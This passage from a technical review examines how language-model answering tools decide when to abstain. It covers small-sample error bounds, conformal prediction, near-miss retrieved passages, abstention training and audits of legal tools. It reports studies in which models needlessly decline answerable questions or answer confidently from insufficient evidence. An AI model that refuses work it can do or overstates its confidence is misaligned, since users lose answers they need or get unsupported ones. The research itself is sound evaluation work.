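The specialised model had lower recall in all three topics, including the two closest to programming. However, recall here is closer to a count of the distinct statements a model wrote than to a measure of its knowledge. The two models' shares for deep learning add up to 99.9%, so the pipeline found almost no overlap between their statements, even though two versions of one model surely share much of their knowledge. Either the pipeline failed to match equivalent statements that were worded differently, or each model listed only a small part of what it could.

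The drop in accepted statements on probabilistic methods, from 81% to 60%, is better evidence that specialisation harmed performance outside the target field because it does not have this problem, though it comes from a single pair of models. A developer should test the general model alongside any specialised one rather than assume that the specialised one performs better in the field.

### What 50 checked answers can show

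Suppose the adapted model answers all 50 of the customs office's questions correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 answers this is 5.8%, and for 300 it is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*. The bound rises fast once there are errors:

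| Errors found | Upper bound from 50 answers | Upper bound from 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 3.5% |

Only the questions that the tool answers count towards *n*. If it answers 20 of the 50 correctly and declines the rest, the upper bound on its error rate when it answers is 13.9%. To support a claim that fewer than 10% of its answers are wrong, it must give at least 29 answers with no errors. For 5% it needs 59, more than the 50 questions the office has.

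The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. An expert who writes 50 questions from memory will probably choose familiar rules. The office also learns less from ten questions about one regulation than from ten questions about different regulations.

Reusing the questions weakens the result further. If a developer tries ten versions of the tool on the same 50 questions and keeps one that made no errors, that version may have avoided errors by chance. A simple correction gives each version a tenth of the 5% risk, which raises the bound from 5.8% to about 10%. So few questions are better used for one final test than for training or choosing between versions.

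### Conformal prediction with a small sample

Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty in MedAbstain. It is attractive for small fields because its guarantee holds for any model and any number of labelled questions. The usual form, split conformal prediction, works like this for multiple-choice questions:

1. Set aside *n* labelled questions that played no part in training. These are the calibration questions.
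2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. Choose a target, such as 90%, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 50 questions this is 45.9, so the 46th score.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is no higher than that cut-off.

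If the 46th score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the system returns the first two.

The guarantee follows from how the new question's score ranks among the calibration scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions. The set contains the right answer when that score is at or below the 46th calibration score, which happens in 46 cases out of 51, or 90.2%.

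But conformal prediction is still limited by a small sample, because 90.2% is an average over all the samples of 50 questions that the office might have drawn. The real coverage for the office's one sample may be higher or lower. The standard deviation of coverage is about 4 percentage points with 50 calibration questions and 0.9 points with 1,000. One in 20 samples of 50 questions gives real coverage below about 83%.

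Coverage also applies to sets of answers, but most people want one answer. Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions at 90% coverage and answers only when its set contains a single option, which happens 200 times. Of the 100 sets that miss the correct answer, 80 could be among those 200. Coverage would still be exactly 90%, but 40% of the answers people saw would be wrong.

Someone who wants to limit wrong answers has to count those instead. One option is to limit the share of all questions that the tool answers wrongly, with an abstention counting as no error. Raising the confidence threshold can only lower this share, so a similar method applies. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which

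(wrong answers + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

and which still meets this condition at every stricter setting. With 50 questions and a target of 10%, the tool may give up to four wrong answers in calibration. With a target of 5% it may give one. With 1% no threshold qualifies, because 1/51 is already about 2%, and the tool would have to abstain on everything.

A tool can meet such a target by rarely answering. If it answers 5 questions in 100 and gets them all wrong, only 5% of questions receive a wrong answer. The share of given answers that are wrong is more useful to someone reading them, but it can go up or down when the threshold rises, so the shortcut above does not apply. The developer can instead fix a threshold beforehand and use the upper bounds from the earlier table, which again means at least 29 answers without an error for a limit of 10%.

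### Borrowing from a richer field

A developer with too few local questions could train a detector on other fields. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* with BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. They used five other question sets as unfamiliar domains, including some with passages from news or web searches. In each test, half the questions came from the original set and half from an unfamiliar one.

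Their detector, called a calibrator, is a small classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It uses seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained and tuned it on 4,000 labelled questions. In one version, half of these came from the original set and half from an unfamiliar domain other than the one in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of unfamiliar domains.

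| Source of the confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, original domain only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, original and another domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect detector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the calibrator on one unfamiliar domain helped it on another, because BERT was overconfident outside its original domain and the calibrator could learn to correct for that. The gain was small, and at 90% accuracy the best version still answered fewer than half as many questions as a perfect detector would have.

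The customs office should be careful with these figures for two reasons. First, they give the best possible coverage at each accuracy, and finding the threshold that achieves it requires labelled answers from the test itself. Kamath and colleagues therefore showed that a borrowed ranking of answers can be useful, but not that a threshold chosen in one field gives the same accuracy in another. Second, the accuracy is an average over familiar and unfamiliar questions. A system that got 90% of 2,800 familiar questions right and 64% of 1,700 unfamiliar ones would reach 80% overall and still be unreliable in the new field.

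Later results also suggest that rankings transfer to new data better than thresholds do. GeoDe and KARL both kept some of their benefit on question sets they had not trained on. But in Sheng and colleagues' tests, nearly identical thresholds gave much lower accuracy in finance than in medicine.

A sensible compromise is to train the detector on fields with more data, fix a strict threshold there, and keep the 50 local questions for testing. These can reveal a threshold that fails badly, but they are too few to confirm that the ranking works well. If the model gets 25 of the 50 right and the detector's AUROC is 0.75, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the true value could be anywhere from close to guessing to very good.

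### Having a model write the questions

Another way round the shortage is to generate questions automatically. In Wang and Lu (2026), *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, one model questions another and searches for the edge of what it knows:

1. GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, proposes a question on a topic.
2. A smaller model, such as Llama 7B Chat, answers it.
3. The system calculates the entropy of the answer, which is high when the smaller model spreads its probability over many possible words.
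4. The questioner earns a reward equal to the change in entropy since the last answer, so it learns to look for places where confidence shifts sharply.

Wang and Lu classify a question as inside the boundary if the entropy is 40 or less and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. Only about a fifth of more than 2,000 answers fell in between. They compared eight methods on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions written by people, and entropy had the best balanced score, at 67% to 70%.

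The generated questions are less convincing. Those classed as beyond the boundary include "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" and "Are there limits to human creativity?", neither of which depends on a missing fact. The entropy of a single word can't exceed about 12 nats even with a vocabulary of 100,000, so a score of 170 must be a sum over many words. A long answer will therefore score high even if the model has every fact it needs.

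Low entropy doesn't prove that a model knows the answer either. One question classed as inside the boundary is which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War", although Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties. Like CoKE's labels, these labels record only the model's confidence, so a customs rule that the model confidently gets wrong would count as known.

Yang and colleagues instead have the model list statements, which someone can then check. Repeatedly asking Llama 3.1 405B "What else?" soon produced mostly repetition. When the model first divided the field into five parts and each part into five more, and then listed statements for all 25, it produced about 20 times as many valid statements. A developer who only asks a model to say what it knows about customs law will greatly underestimate its knowledge.

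This approach cannot find gaps in subtopics that the model fails to list. The model writes the list itself, so a procedure that was not in its training data will be missing from both the list and the answers. An expert or the official manual's table of contents would be a better source of subtopics.

### Who checks the answers?

Yang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judge the statements, and machine-learning researchers checked 96 of its verdicts. The researchers rejected only 1 of the 48 statements the model accepted, and would have kept 9 of the 48 it rejected. The agreement is good, though one error in 48 still leaves an upper bound of about 9.5% on the error rate among accepted statements.

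The researchers accepted 56 statements, confirming 45 as correct and classing the other 11 as niche but plausible. They counted this as an error rate of zero. That may be close to the truth in machine learning, where experts and reference works are plentiful. But in a field with little text, an invented rule would also look niche and plausible, and a judging model trained on the same sparse text would have no better way to tell that it was invented.

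Generating questions from the field's documents avoids part of this problem, because each answer comes with a passage that an expert can check in much less time than it takes to write a question. The check is still necessary because automatic methods make mistakes that are hard to notice, as the answerable questions in MedAbstain showed.

The office could generate 1,000 questions from its manual and have the expert check a random 50. If all 50 reference answers are right, up to about 5.8% of the rest may still be wrong, so a measured error rate of 3% for the model would be unreliable. The expert's time is better spent on questions where the model's answer differs from the reference answer. If there are 60 of these, the expert can settle them all, then check a random sample of the matching answers for shared errors. That sample matters most when one model wrote the questions and a related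 one answers them, because both may have misread the same rule.

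## What irrelevant and incomplete retrieved passages do

The customs office could leave the model's weights unchanged and have it search the manual for each question. The search tool puts the closest matches, often five or ten passages, in the prompt even when the manual doesn't contain the answer. Someone who asks for the 2026 duty on electric bicycles may get the duty on motorcycles, the 2023 duty on electric bicycles or a neighbouring country's rate.

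Searches of small specialist collections are especially likely to return such near misses. A common fact may appear on hundreds of web pages, so a search that misses one page will probably find another, but a manual states a rule once or not at all. The manual's other passages use the same vocabulary, so the closest match can look right and still concern the wrong drug, version or jurisdiction.

Irrelevant passages mislead models more when they resemble relevant ones than when they are random. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a test on legal questions in which the researchers removed the supporting passage and others on its topic, then filled the prompt with ten of the remaining passages. Models declined to answer 95% of the time when the ten passages were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when any of three common search methods had picked them.

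The wording of a question can also lead the search to return near misses. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test built around a game, each question opens with a short account of a player's situation. For 71% of the questions that had no answer in the collection, the search returned a passage that the researchers had used to write that account. Ten models abstained on 57.4% of these unanswerable questions without the account and on 50.9% with it. Professional users often describe their case before they ask, so a test made of short questions without background may overstate how often a tool will abstain in practice.

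### Irrelevant, incomplete and contradictory passages

Studies use "noise" for several different problems. The examples below are possible search results for the question about electric bicycles.

| Passage | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | The 2026 duty on electric bicycles is 6% | Nothing |
| Irrelevant | The 2026 duty on car tyres is 4% | The whole answer |
| Incomplete | Electric bicycles take the rate for light vehicles, which depends on motor power | The motor's power and the rates |
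| Contradictory | One notice gives 6% for 2026 and another gives 10% | Which notice is in force |

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible answer to the question. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, passages that state only that his mother was born in New York are insufficient. They become sufficient if they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

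A system can apply this definition while it is running, because it doesn't require a reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, while checking whether the passages contained the reference answer agreed on 81%. However, sufficient context can be wrong, since an undated passage with the 2023 duty would pass the check.

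*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a finer test for scientific claims. A language model splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A second model compares each condition with each sentence of evidence and labels the condition supported, contradicted or missing. The system accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them. Otherwise it reports that there is not enough information.

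Their rule for yes-or-no medical questions is looser and could accept evidence that only partly matches the question. The system answers "yes" if the evidence supports one critical condition and contradicts none. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers mortality in children, and the abstract reports lower mortality in adults. The system could find the condition about mortality supported and the condition about children missing, and answer "yes". A confidence threshold might not prevent this, because the confidence score comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that abstaining at low confidence reduced errors substantially, but that average doesn't show how the system handles evidence that leaves out a critical condition.

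### Ten passages, with and without the answer

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* separates the effect of the passages from what the model already knows. The researchers graded short factual questions much as Gekhman and colleagues did, and decided a model should answer those graded HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown and decline the rest. They then added passages to the prompt, finding the irrelevant ones by searching for text that resembled the question but lacked the answer.

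The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Overall accuracy counts right answers plus abstentions on questions the model should decline. The other columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Passages in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0.43 |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% | 0.29 |
| Nine irrelevant, one supporting | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0.86 |

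One supporting passage was enough to double overall accuracy, even among nine irrelevant ones. With no supporting passage, the model lost almost three-quarters of its right answers. It declined to answer a third of the questions, more than before, but gave nearly as many wrong answers.

The harm from irrelevant passages is clearest on questions the model should answer, where they caused both needless abstention and more wrong answers. Without passages, the model declined none of these questions and got 22% wrong. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 36% and got 50% wrong.

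Irrelevant passages also made confidence less reliable. For English questions, the researchers used a Llama model and measured its confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. The Brier score of this confidence measure, where lower is better, was 0.13 without passages, 0.19 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.03 with one supporting passage among nine irrelevant ones. Adding ten more irrelevant passages to a prompt that already had a supporting one hardly changed the score. At least for short questions that need only one fact, finding a supporting passage seems to matter much more than avoiding irrelevant ones.

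R-Tuning made the needless abstention worse. After this training, Qwen with no passages declined 10.5% of the questions it should have answered. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 68%. The training had used questions without passages. A model trained to decline when its confidence is low may also decline when irrelevant text lowers its confidence on a question it could otherwise answer.

### False confidence or needless abstention?

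Joren and colleagues emphasise the opposite error, answering when the model should abstain. They tested models on three sets of general questions, some of which require combining several facts. When the retrieved passages were insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Larger models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered well with sufficient passages but often failed to abstain without them. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even when the passages were sufficient.

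The two studies are compatible. Qwen also gave more wrong answers than abstentions when all ten passages were irrelevant. Its abstentions look needless only because the researchers had checked which questions it could answer on its own. Without that check, a tester would probably have counted some of the abstentions as appropriate caution.

Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would be a poor fix because it would discard many correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from the models' weights. Others were to questions the models could not answer without passages, so incomplete passages can supply missing information, though a few of the answers may have been lucky guesses.

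How close the retrieved passages come to the answer partly determines whether a model errs towards false confidence or needless abstention. The best evidence on this comes from a specialist field, in *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), which studied passages that name only the family a disease belongs to. For example, the drug lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage may say only that it treats hyperlipidemia, a broader group of conditions with high blood fats. Such a passage is accurate and relevant but too vague to settle the answer.

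Such passages are common. In Wikipedia and research abstracts on 574 drugs, the text named only the disease family for 20% of the diseases a drug treats and for 7% of the contraindications. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions that offered the right disease, four closely related diseases and "Not enough information to tell". Each cell in the table below gives the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

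| Model | Page names the disease | Page names only its family | Page names neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72%, 4%, 25% | 27%, 18%, 55% | 14%, 3%, 84% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 73%, 8%, 20% | 30%, 27%, 43% | 15%, 10%, 75% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 77%, 15%, 8% | 37%, 45%, 18% | 31%, 24%, 45% |

All three models declined to answer much less often when the page named the family than when it named neither, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. But the columns cover different questions, and those in the middle column were harder. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared each model's response to the same question with and without the page. In this comparison, abstention rose 13.8 points less with a page that named only the family than with a page that named neither.

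They also edited the pages for 130 questions to test whether the family's name was the cause. In one version they replaced the disease's name with its family's name, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Models abstained 17.4 points less often on the version with the family's name. This is strong evidence, because the question, the options and the rest of the page were the same in both versions.

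Filtering answers by the model's confidence did not remove the errors, and neither did an instruction to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category. Using a larger model also made little difference. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen abstained on 59% of the family-only questions and 86% of those where the page named neither, almost the same rates as the 7-billion version. The effect also appeared on 900 questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate others, where the page might name only the genus. The experiments did not test models with more than 14 billion parameters, so larger models might still resist the effect.

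A better search tool can make false confidence more likely. These are the results in *DeclineCraft* for Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters:

| Search method | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 77.3% | 64.8% |
| Matching keywords and meaning | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| The same, with the query rewritten and the results re-ranked | 67.0% | 71.2% |

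The better methods found more useful passages for answerable questions and, presumably, more convincing passages that still lacked the answer for unanswerable ones. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of the sources it compared, web search gave the best answers but weaker abstention than a poor collection, which ranked second for abstention. Models abstained almost perfectly when every retrieved passage indicated that the question was unanswerable, but only 13–22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions did so. Such passages may be even rarer in a specialist collection, because manuals rarely list what they leave out.

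Irrelevant text does less harm where the model knows the subject well. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that the system had retrieved. Accuracy held up on ODEX, a set of programming tasks that the base model already did well on, but fell sharply on two other tasks. If this pattern holds across fields, poor search results will do the most harm where the model most needs to search.

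Earlier messages in the conversation also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that search for evidence after an earlier message has suggested an answer. With neutral evidence, a confident suggestion in the model's own earlier message reduced abstention by 32 points for Gemma and 7 points for gpt-oss, two open models. A user who insisted on an answer raised abstention by 41 points for gpt-oss but hardly changed it for Gemma. A third model, Nemotron, almost never abstained under any wording. The rise for gpt-oss may not reflect caution about the evidence, because the insistent message asked the model to confirm a claim, and the scoring counted a reply that it could not do so as abstention.

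### When a passage is wrong

Telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing gives it no reason to abstain when the evidence is present but false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models with five passages in every prompt, under four conditions: all five support the answer, three support it and two are near misses, all five are near misses, or four are near misses and the fifth has been altered by the experimenters. According to Rayeed and colleagues' summary, prompting a model to abstain worked when the answer was missing but failed when a passage was misleading.

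For the customs office, the most likely misleading passage is one from an old edition of its own manual. A check that compares only the question and the passage can't catch this, because the old edition answers the question clearly. The office could label every passage with its date and jurisdiction and remove those that don't apply before searching. Someone would have to keep the labels current, but this method doesn't depend on the model detecting that a passage doesn't apply.

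Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, asked models to judge before answering whether they could answer a question, and afterwards whether their answer was right. The models were highly confident in their own knowledge and struggled when a passage conflicted with it. Giving them retrieved documents improved their judgement of what they knew. In the 2025 version, Ren and colleagues add that both the answers and the judgements depended heavily on how relevant the documents were to the question. This fits the ten-passage experiment, where one supporting passage greatly improved the model's calibration and irrelevant passages made it worse.

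### Training with passages in the prompt

Developers can train a model on questions paired with retrieved passages. The experiments in this part of the section used general factual questions and models with at most 13 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to a specialist collection or a leading commercial model.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compares several versions of this training, which it calls in-context fine-tuning. In one version, every training prompt contained only irrelevant passages, and the target was the real answer if the model knew it unaided and "I don't know" if it did not. In another, every prompt contained supporting passages and the target was always the real answer. A combined version used the prompts with only irrelevant passages together with mixed prompts, whose target was always the real answer. The table gives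 the shares of questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Ten irrelevant passages | Nine irrelevant, one supporting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11%, 53%, 36% | 86%, 14%, 0% |
| R-Tuning without passages | 8%, 20%, 72% | 79%, 14%, 7% |
| Irrelevant passages only | 33%, 24%, 42% | 64%, 13%, 23% |
| Supporting passages only | 40%, 60%, 0% | 83%, 17%, 0% |
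| Combined | 41%, 53%, 6% | 83%, 17%, 0% |

Training on irrelevant passages tripled the right answers and halved the wrong ones when the search had failed. But it also made the model rely less on passages in general. With a supporting passage available, the trained model answered only 64% of questions correctly, against 86% for the untrained model. The published overall accuracy understates this loss (0.79 against 0.86) because it counts an abstention as correct if the model could not answer unaided, even when the passage contains the answer. The combined training avoided most of the loss but made the model answer almost every question.

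Which version is better depends on how often the search fails. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, then by these figures training on irrelevant passages raises the total score only when the search fails for more than about 29% of questions. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold drops to about 15%. A search of a small collection could easily fail that often, and the developer can estimate the rate by having an expert read the passages returned for a sample of real questions.

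Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, train for all four combinations of what the model knows and what the passages supply. They use direct preference optimisation, a method that shows the model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In their notation, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(τ × (log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)))

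where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss is small when the model already gives the preferred response a much higher probability. The pairs come from this scheme:

| Model knows | Passages supply the answer | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Right answer | A wrong answer given after reading the passages; "I don't know" |
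| No | Yes | Right answer | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the right answer |

In the last row, the researchers reject even the right answer. They reason that the model has no basis for it, so rewarding it would encourage guessing.

They built 10,000 pairs from general questions and applied the method to models already trained to cope with noisy passages. The next table gives the results for the version based on Llama 2 7B.

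| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the model or the passages could supply one | 70.2% | 63.7% |
| Right answers where only the model could | 76.3% | 68.9% |
| Right answers where only the passages could | 61.7% | 52.8% |
| Abstention where neither could | 0% | 65.0% |
| Share of given answers that were right | 46.2% | 65.5% |

The model went from never abstaining to abstaining on about two-thirds of the questions it could not answer. However, it lost about 7 to 9 points on questions where only one source had the answer, and 38% of its abstentions were unnecessary. This is probably a good trade-off for a tool that passes declined questions to a person.

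Training with both labels worked better than training with either alone. Sun and colleagues' model reached an overall accuracy of 64.1% with both, 58.9% with only the label for the passages, and 45.8% with only the label for the model's own knowledge. Of 3,610 real search queries, only 40 had an answer that was missing from the passages but that Llama 2 7B could give from its own knowledge. Removing such examples from training lowered accuracy on that group from 68.9% to 47.9%. A developer with a few hundred questions might therefore have almost none of the examples that train a model to disregard bad passages. Sun and colleagues say the method needs further testing in specialist fields.

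### Deciding whether to trust or search at all

A system can also avoid irrelevant passages by answering without them when the model is sure. The two-stage rule in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* works as follows:

1. Sample answers without passages and measure the model's uncertainty.
2. Sample answers with passages and measure how much the uncertainty changes.
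3. Use the unaided uncertainty and the change to infer whether the model knows the answer, whether the passages help, or neither.
4. Apply an abstention threshold only in the last case.

The researchers compared this with a single threshold on the model's confidence after it had read the passages. All ten passages were irrelevant. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then over-abstention.

| Training | Single threshold | Two-stage rule |
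|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44, 77% | 0.52, 28% |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.67, 46% | 0.73, 18% |
| Supporting passages only | 0.68, 24% | 0.70, 11% |

For the model trained on irrelevant passages, the rule cut over-abstention from 46% to 18% and reduced wrong answers to questions the model should get right. But it roughly doubles the amount of sampling, and the developer needs labelled questions to set the thresholds. The test conditions also suited the rule, because all the passages were irrelevant and ignoring them was never a mistake. If the customs duty has changed and the model is confident about the old rate, the rule may lead it to answer from memory and ignore a correct passage.

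Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, make the decision earlier and skip the search altogether. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, called it known if a score passed 0.9, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict that label from the question. One version scores a question by the share of right answers. The other needs no reference answers and scores agreement as

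certainty = 1 − *H* ÷ log₂ *k*

where *H* is the entropy of the answers and *k* is the number of different ones. This is very strict. If 29 of the 30 answers agree and one differs, certainty is only 0.79, so by this formula a question would count as known only if all 30 agree. That may explain why this version still searched for most questions.

The researchers tested KBM on eleven question sets with Google as the search tool. Most cover general knowledge, but one, MLEC, consists of Chinese medical exam questions.

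| System | Average accuracy, share searched | Medical accuracy, share searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 53.4%, 0% | 74.3%, 0% |
| Always searches | 79.2%, 100% | 68.4%, 100% |
| KBM, trained on right answers | 78.8%, 67.5% | 73.3%, 30.2% |
| KBM, trained on agreement | 79.2%, 86.5% | 71.7%, 69.0% |

On average, training on right answers avoided about a third of the searches and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Searching for the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 74.7% accuracy, so KBM had learned something useful about which questions to search for. On the medical questions, always searching lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. KBM avoided most of that loss, but never searching would still have been slightly better.

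Searching does the most harm where the model was already right. If the model answers a question correctly in all 30 samples, searching can only lower its accuracy, and if it is correct in 80% of them, searching can raise its accuracy by at most 20 points. KBM is also limited in a field with little data, because it will search for almost everything if the model knows little. It searched for 94% of one set of obscure Chinese questions, which the model could answer only 24% of the time. KBM also doesn't decide whether to abstain when the search finds nothing useful, so the tool needs another check for that.

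### Checking whether the passages contain the answer

Joren and colleagues decided when a model should abstain by combining its confidence with a separate, cheaper model's judgment of whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. With this method, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models were right 2–10% more often when they answered. Fine-tuning was less successful, making Mistral 3 abstain more but give fewer right answers.

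A probe can do the same check on an open model's activations. Developers need negative examples to train it, and the easiest way to make one is to leave the passage blank. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, tested whether blank passages are good enough. They trained one probe on unanswerable questions with the original passage, which discussed the subject but lacked the answer, and another on the same questions without the passage. They then calibrated both on the same labelled examples with real passages.

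On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, training the probe with real passages instead of blanks raised AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 for Gemma 2 9B. Brier scores improved from 0.106 to 0.088 and from 0.121 to 0.099, respectively. AUROC measures ranking, so adjusting the threshold can't remove the difference. A probe trained on blanks may partly learn to detect whether there is any text, which is useless when the search always returns some.

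The researchers then used the probes to decide which of each model's answers to keep. They scored the results by word overlap with the reference answer, with 100 as a perfect score, and counted abstaining on an unanswerable question as correct.

| Answers kept | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Those passed by the probe trained on blanks | 78.7 | 76.9 |
| Those passed by the probe trained on real passages | 82.7 | 78.9 |

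The better probe scored higher because it kept more right answers, but it also kept more answers to unanswerable questions. A drug safety tool would need a stricter threshold than one chosen for this score. For Qwen, the gain over keeping every answer was small enough to be due to chance.

The advantage also depended on the probe's design, disappearing or reversing in some tests that used the model's last layer or a simpler kind of probe. The researchers' second question set, based on fictional documents, was less informative because a classifier given only the number of words in the question and passage did better than the probes at a threshold of 50%.

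A developer with a small collection can produce realistic negative examples with little work. For each question with a known supporting passage, the developer removes that passage and any others that state the answer, runs the search again and keeps the results. These are the near misses the finished tool will retrieve. Someone still has to check a sample, because a remaining passage may answer the question in different words.

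### Removing what the model remembers

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, try to prevent a model from memorising facts in the first place. Before pretraining, software replaces the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. The model can still learn how language works and how to read a passage, but it has few names to attach facts to. When the model is used, the software replaces the names in the question and passages, then restores them in the answer.

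The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text, one with this change and one without. The largest models had 3 billion parameters. The table gives results for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions without passages | 27.3% right | 2.1% right |
| Real search queries with retrieved passages | 35.7% right, 11% declined | 44.9% right, 19% declined |
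| Trivia with retrieved passages | 52.8% right, 10% declined | 63.4% right, 17% declined |
| Unsupported answers to search queries when using a search tool | 21.5% | 13.2% |

When given passages, the model trained without names gave more right answers and abstained more often. Its average score was also higher when the search had missed the supporting passage (62.7 against 54.3). However, it lost nearly everything it could state without passages, so it has little to fall back on when the search fails. That might not matter to a hospital that forbids answers without a source.

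The method requires pretraining a model from scratch, which is far beyond a small organisation's means, and both models in each pair were tiny by current standards. It may also work less well in a technical field. The software missed 10–13% of names, and the researchers believe the missed names are more often rare ones. Its standard set of name types has no category for diseases, so a medical version would need different software to hide the facts that matter most.

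### From a near miss to a short list

Rayeed and colleagues tried to use incomplete passages, whereas the remedies above have the system ignore them or abstain. If a page says that a drug treats hyperlipidemia, a medical ontology (a database that groups diseases into families) can list the specific diseases in that family. The system then chooses from those few candidates rather than from all diseases.

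The researchers tested this on 410 facts for which the text named only the disease family. When they supplied the correct family, the ontology's list contained the right disease 98.5% of the time. When the family had to be found automatically, matching the text against the ontology's names produced a usable list with the right answer for only 19.8% of the facts. Having Qwen2.5 7B choose among the families on the page raised this to 30.0%. The share of facts with a correct final answer rose from 10.0% to 26.8%.

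In the last step, choosing the disease on the list with the most research abstracts, without considering the drug, worked better than asking the model. That shortcut would be dangerous for a rare disease because it always favours more common ones.

Rather than pick one candidate, a tool could report that the source names only the family, show the passage and list the members for a pharmacist to check. The customs tool could do the same with a tariff heading and the products under it. This reply gives the user more information than "I don't know" and makes no claim that the passage can't support, but a test that allows only an answer or an abstention can't give it credit.

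## Audits of legal and clinical answering tools

The experiments above control which passages a model receives. A lawyer or doctor who subscribes to an answering tool gets a fixed combination of documents, search software and model, and usually can't see how the parts interact. An audit tests the whole combination by asking it professional questions and checking the answers. In the legal audits below, tools that search documents still gave many false answers, and one with a fairly low error rate rarely gave a usable answer.

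### Three commercial products and 202 questions

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products from the two companies that dominate American legal research. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, search court decisions and legislation. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides to legal practice that the company's lawyers write.

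The researchers registered their 202 questions on 22 March 2024, before the test, so they could not pick questions they had seen the tools fail, although they had already tried one. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar examinations. Another 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

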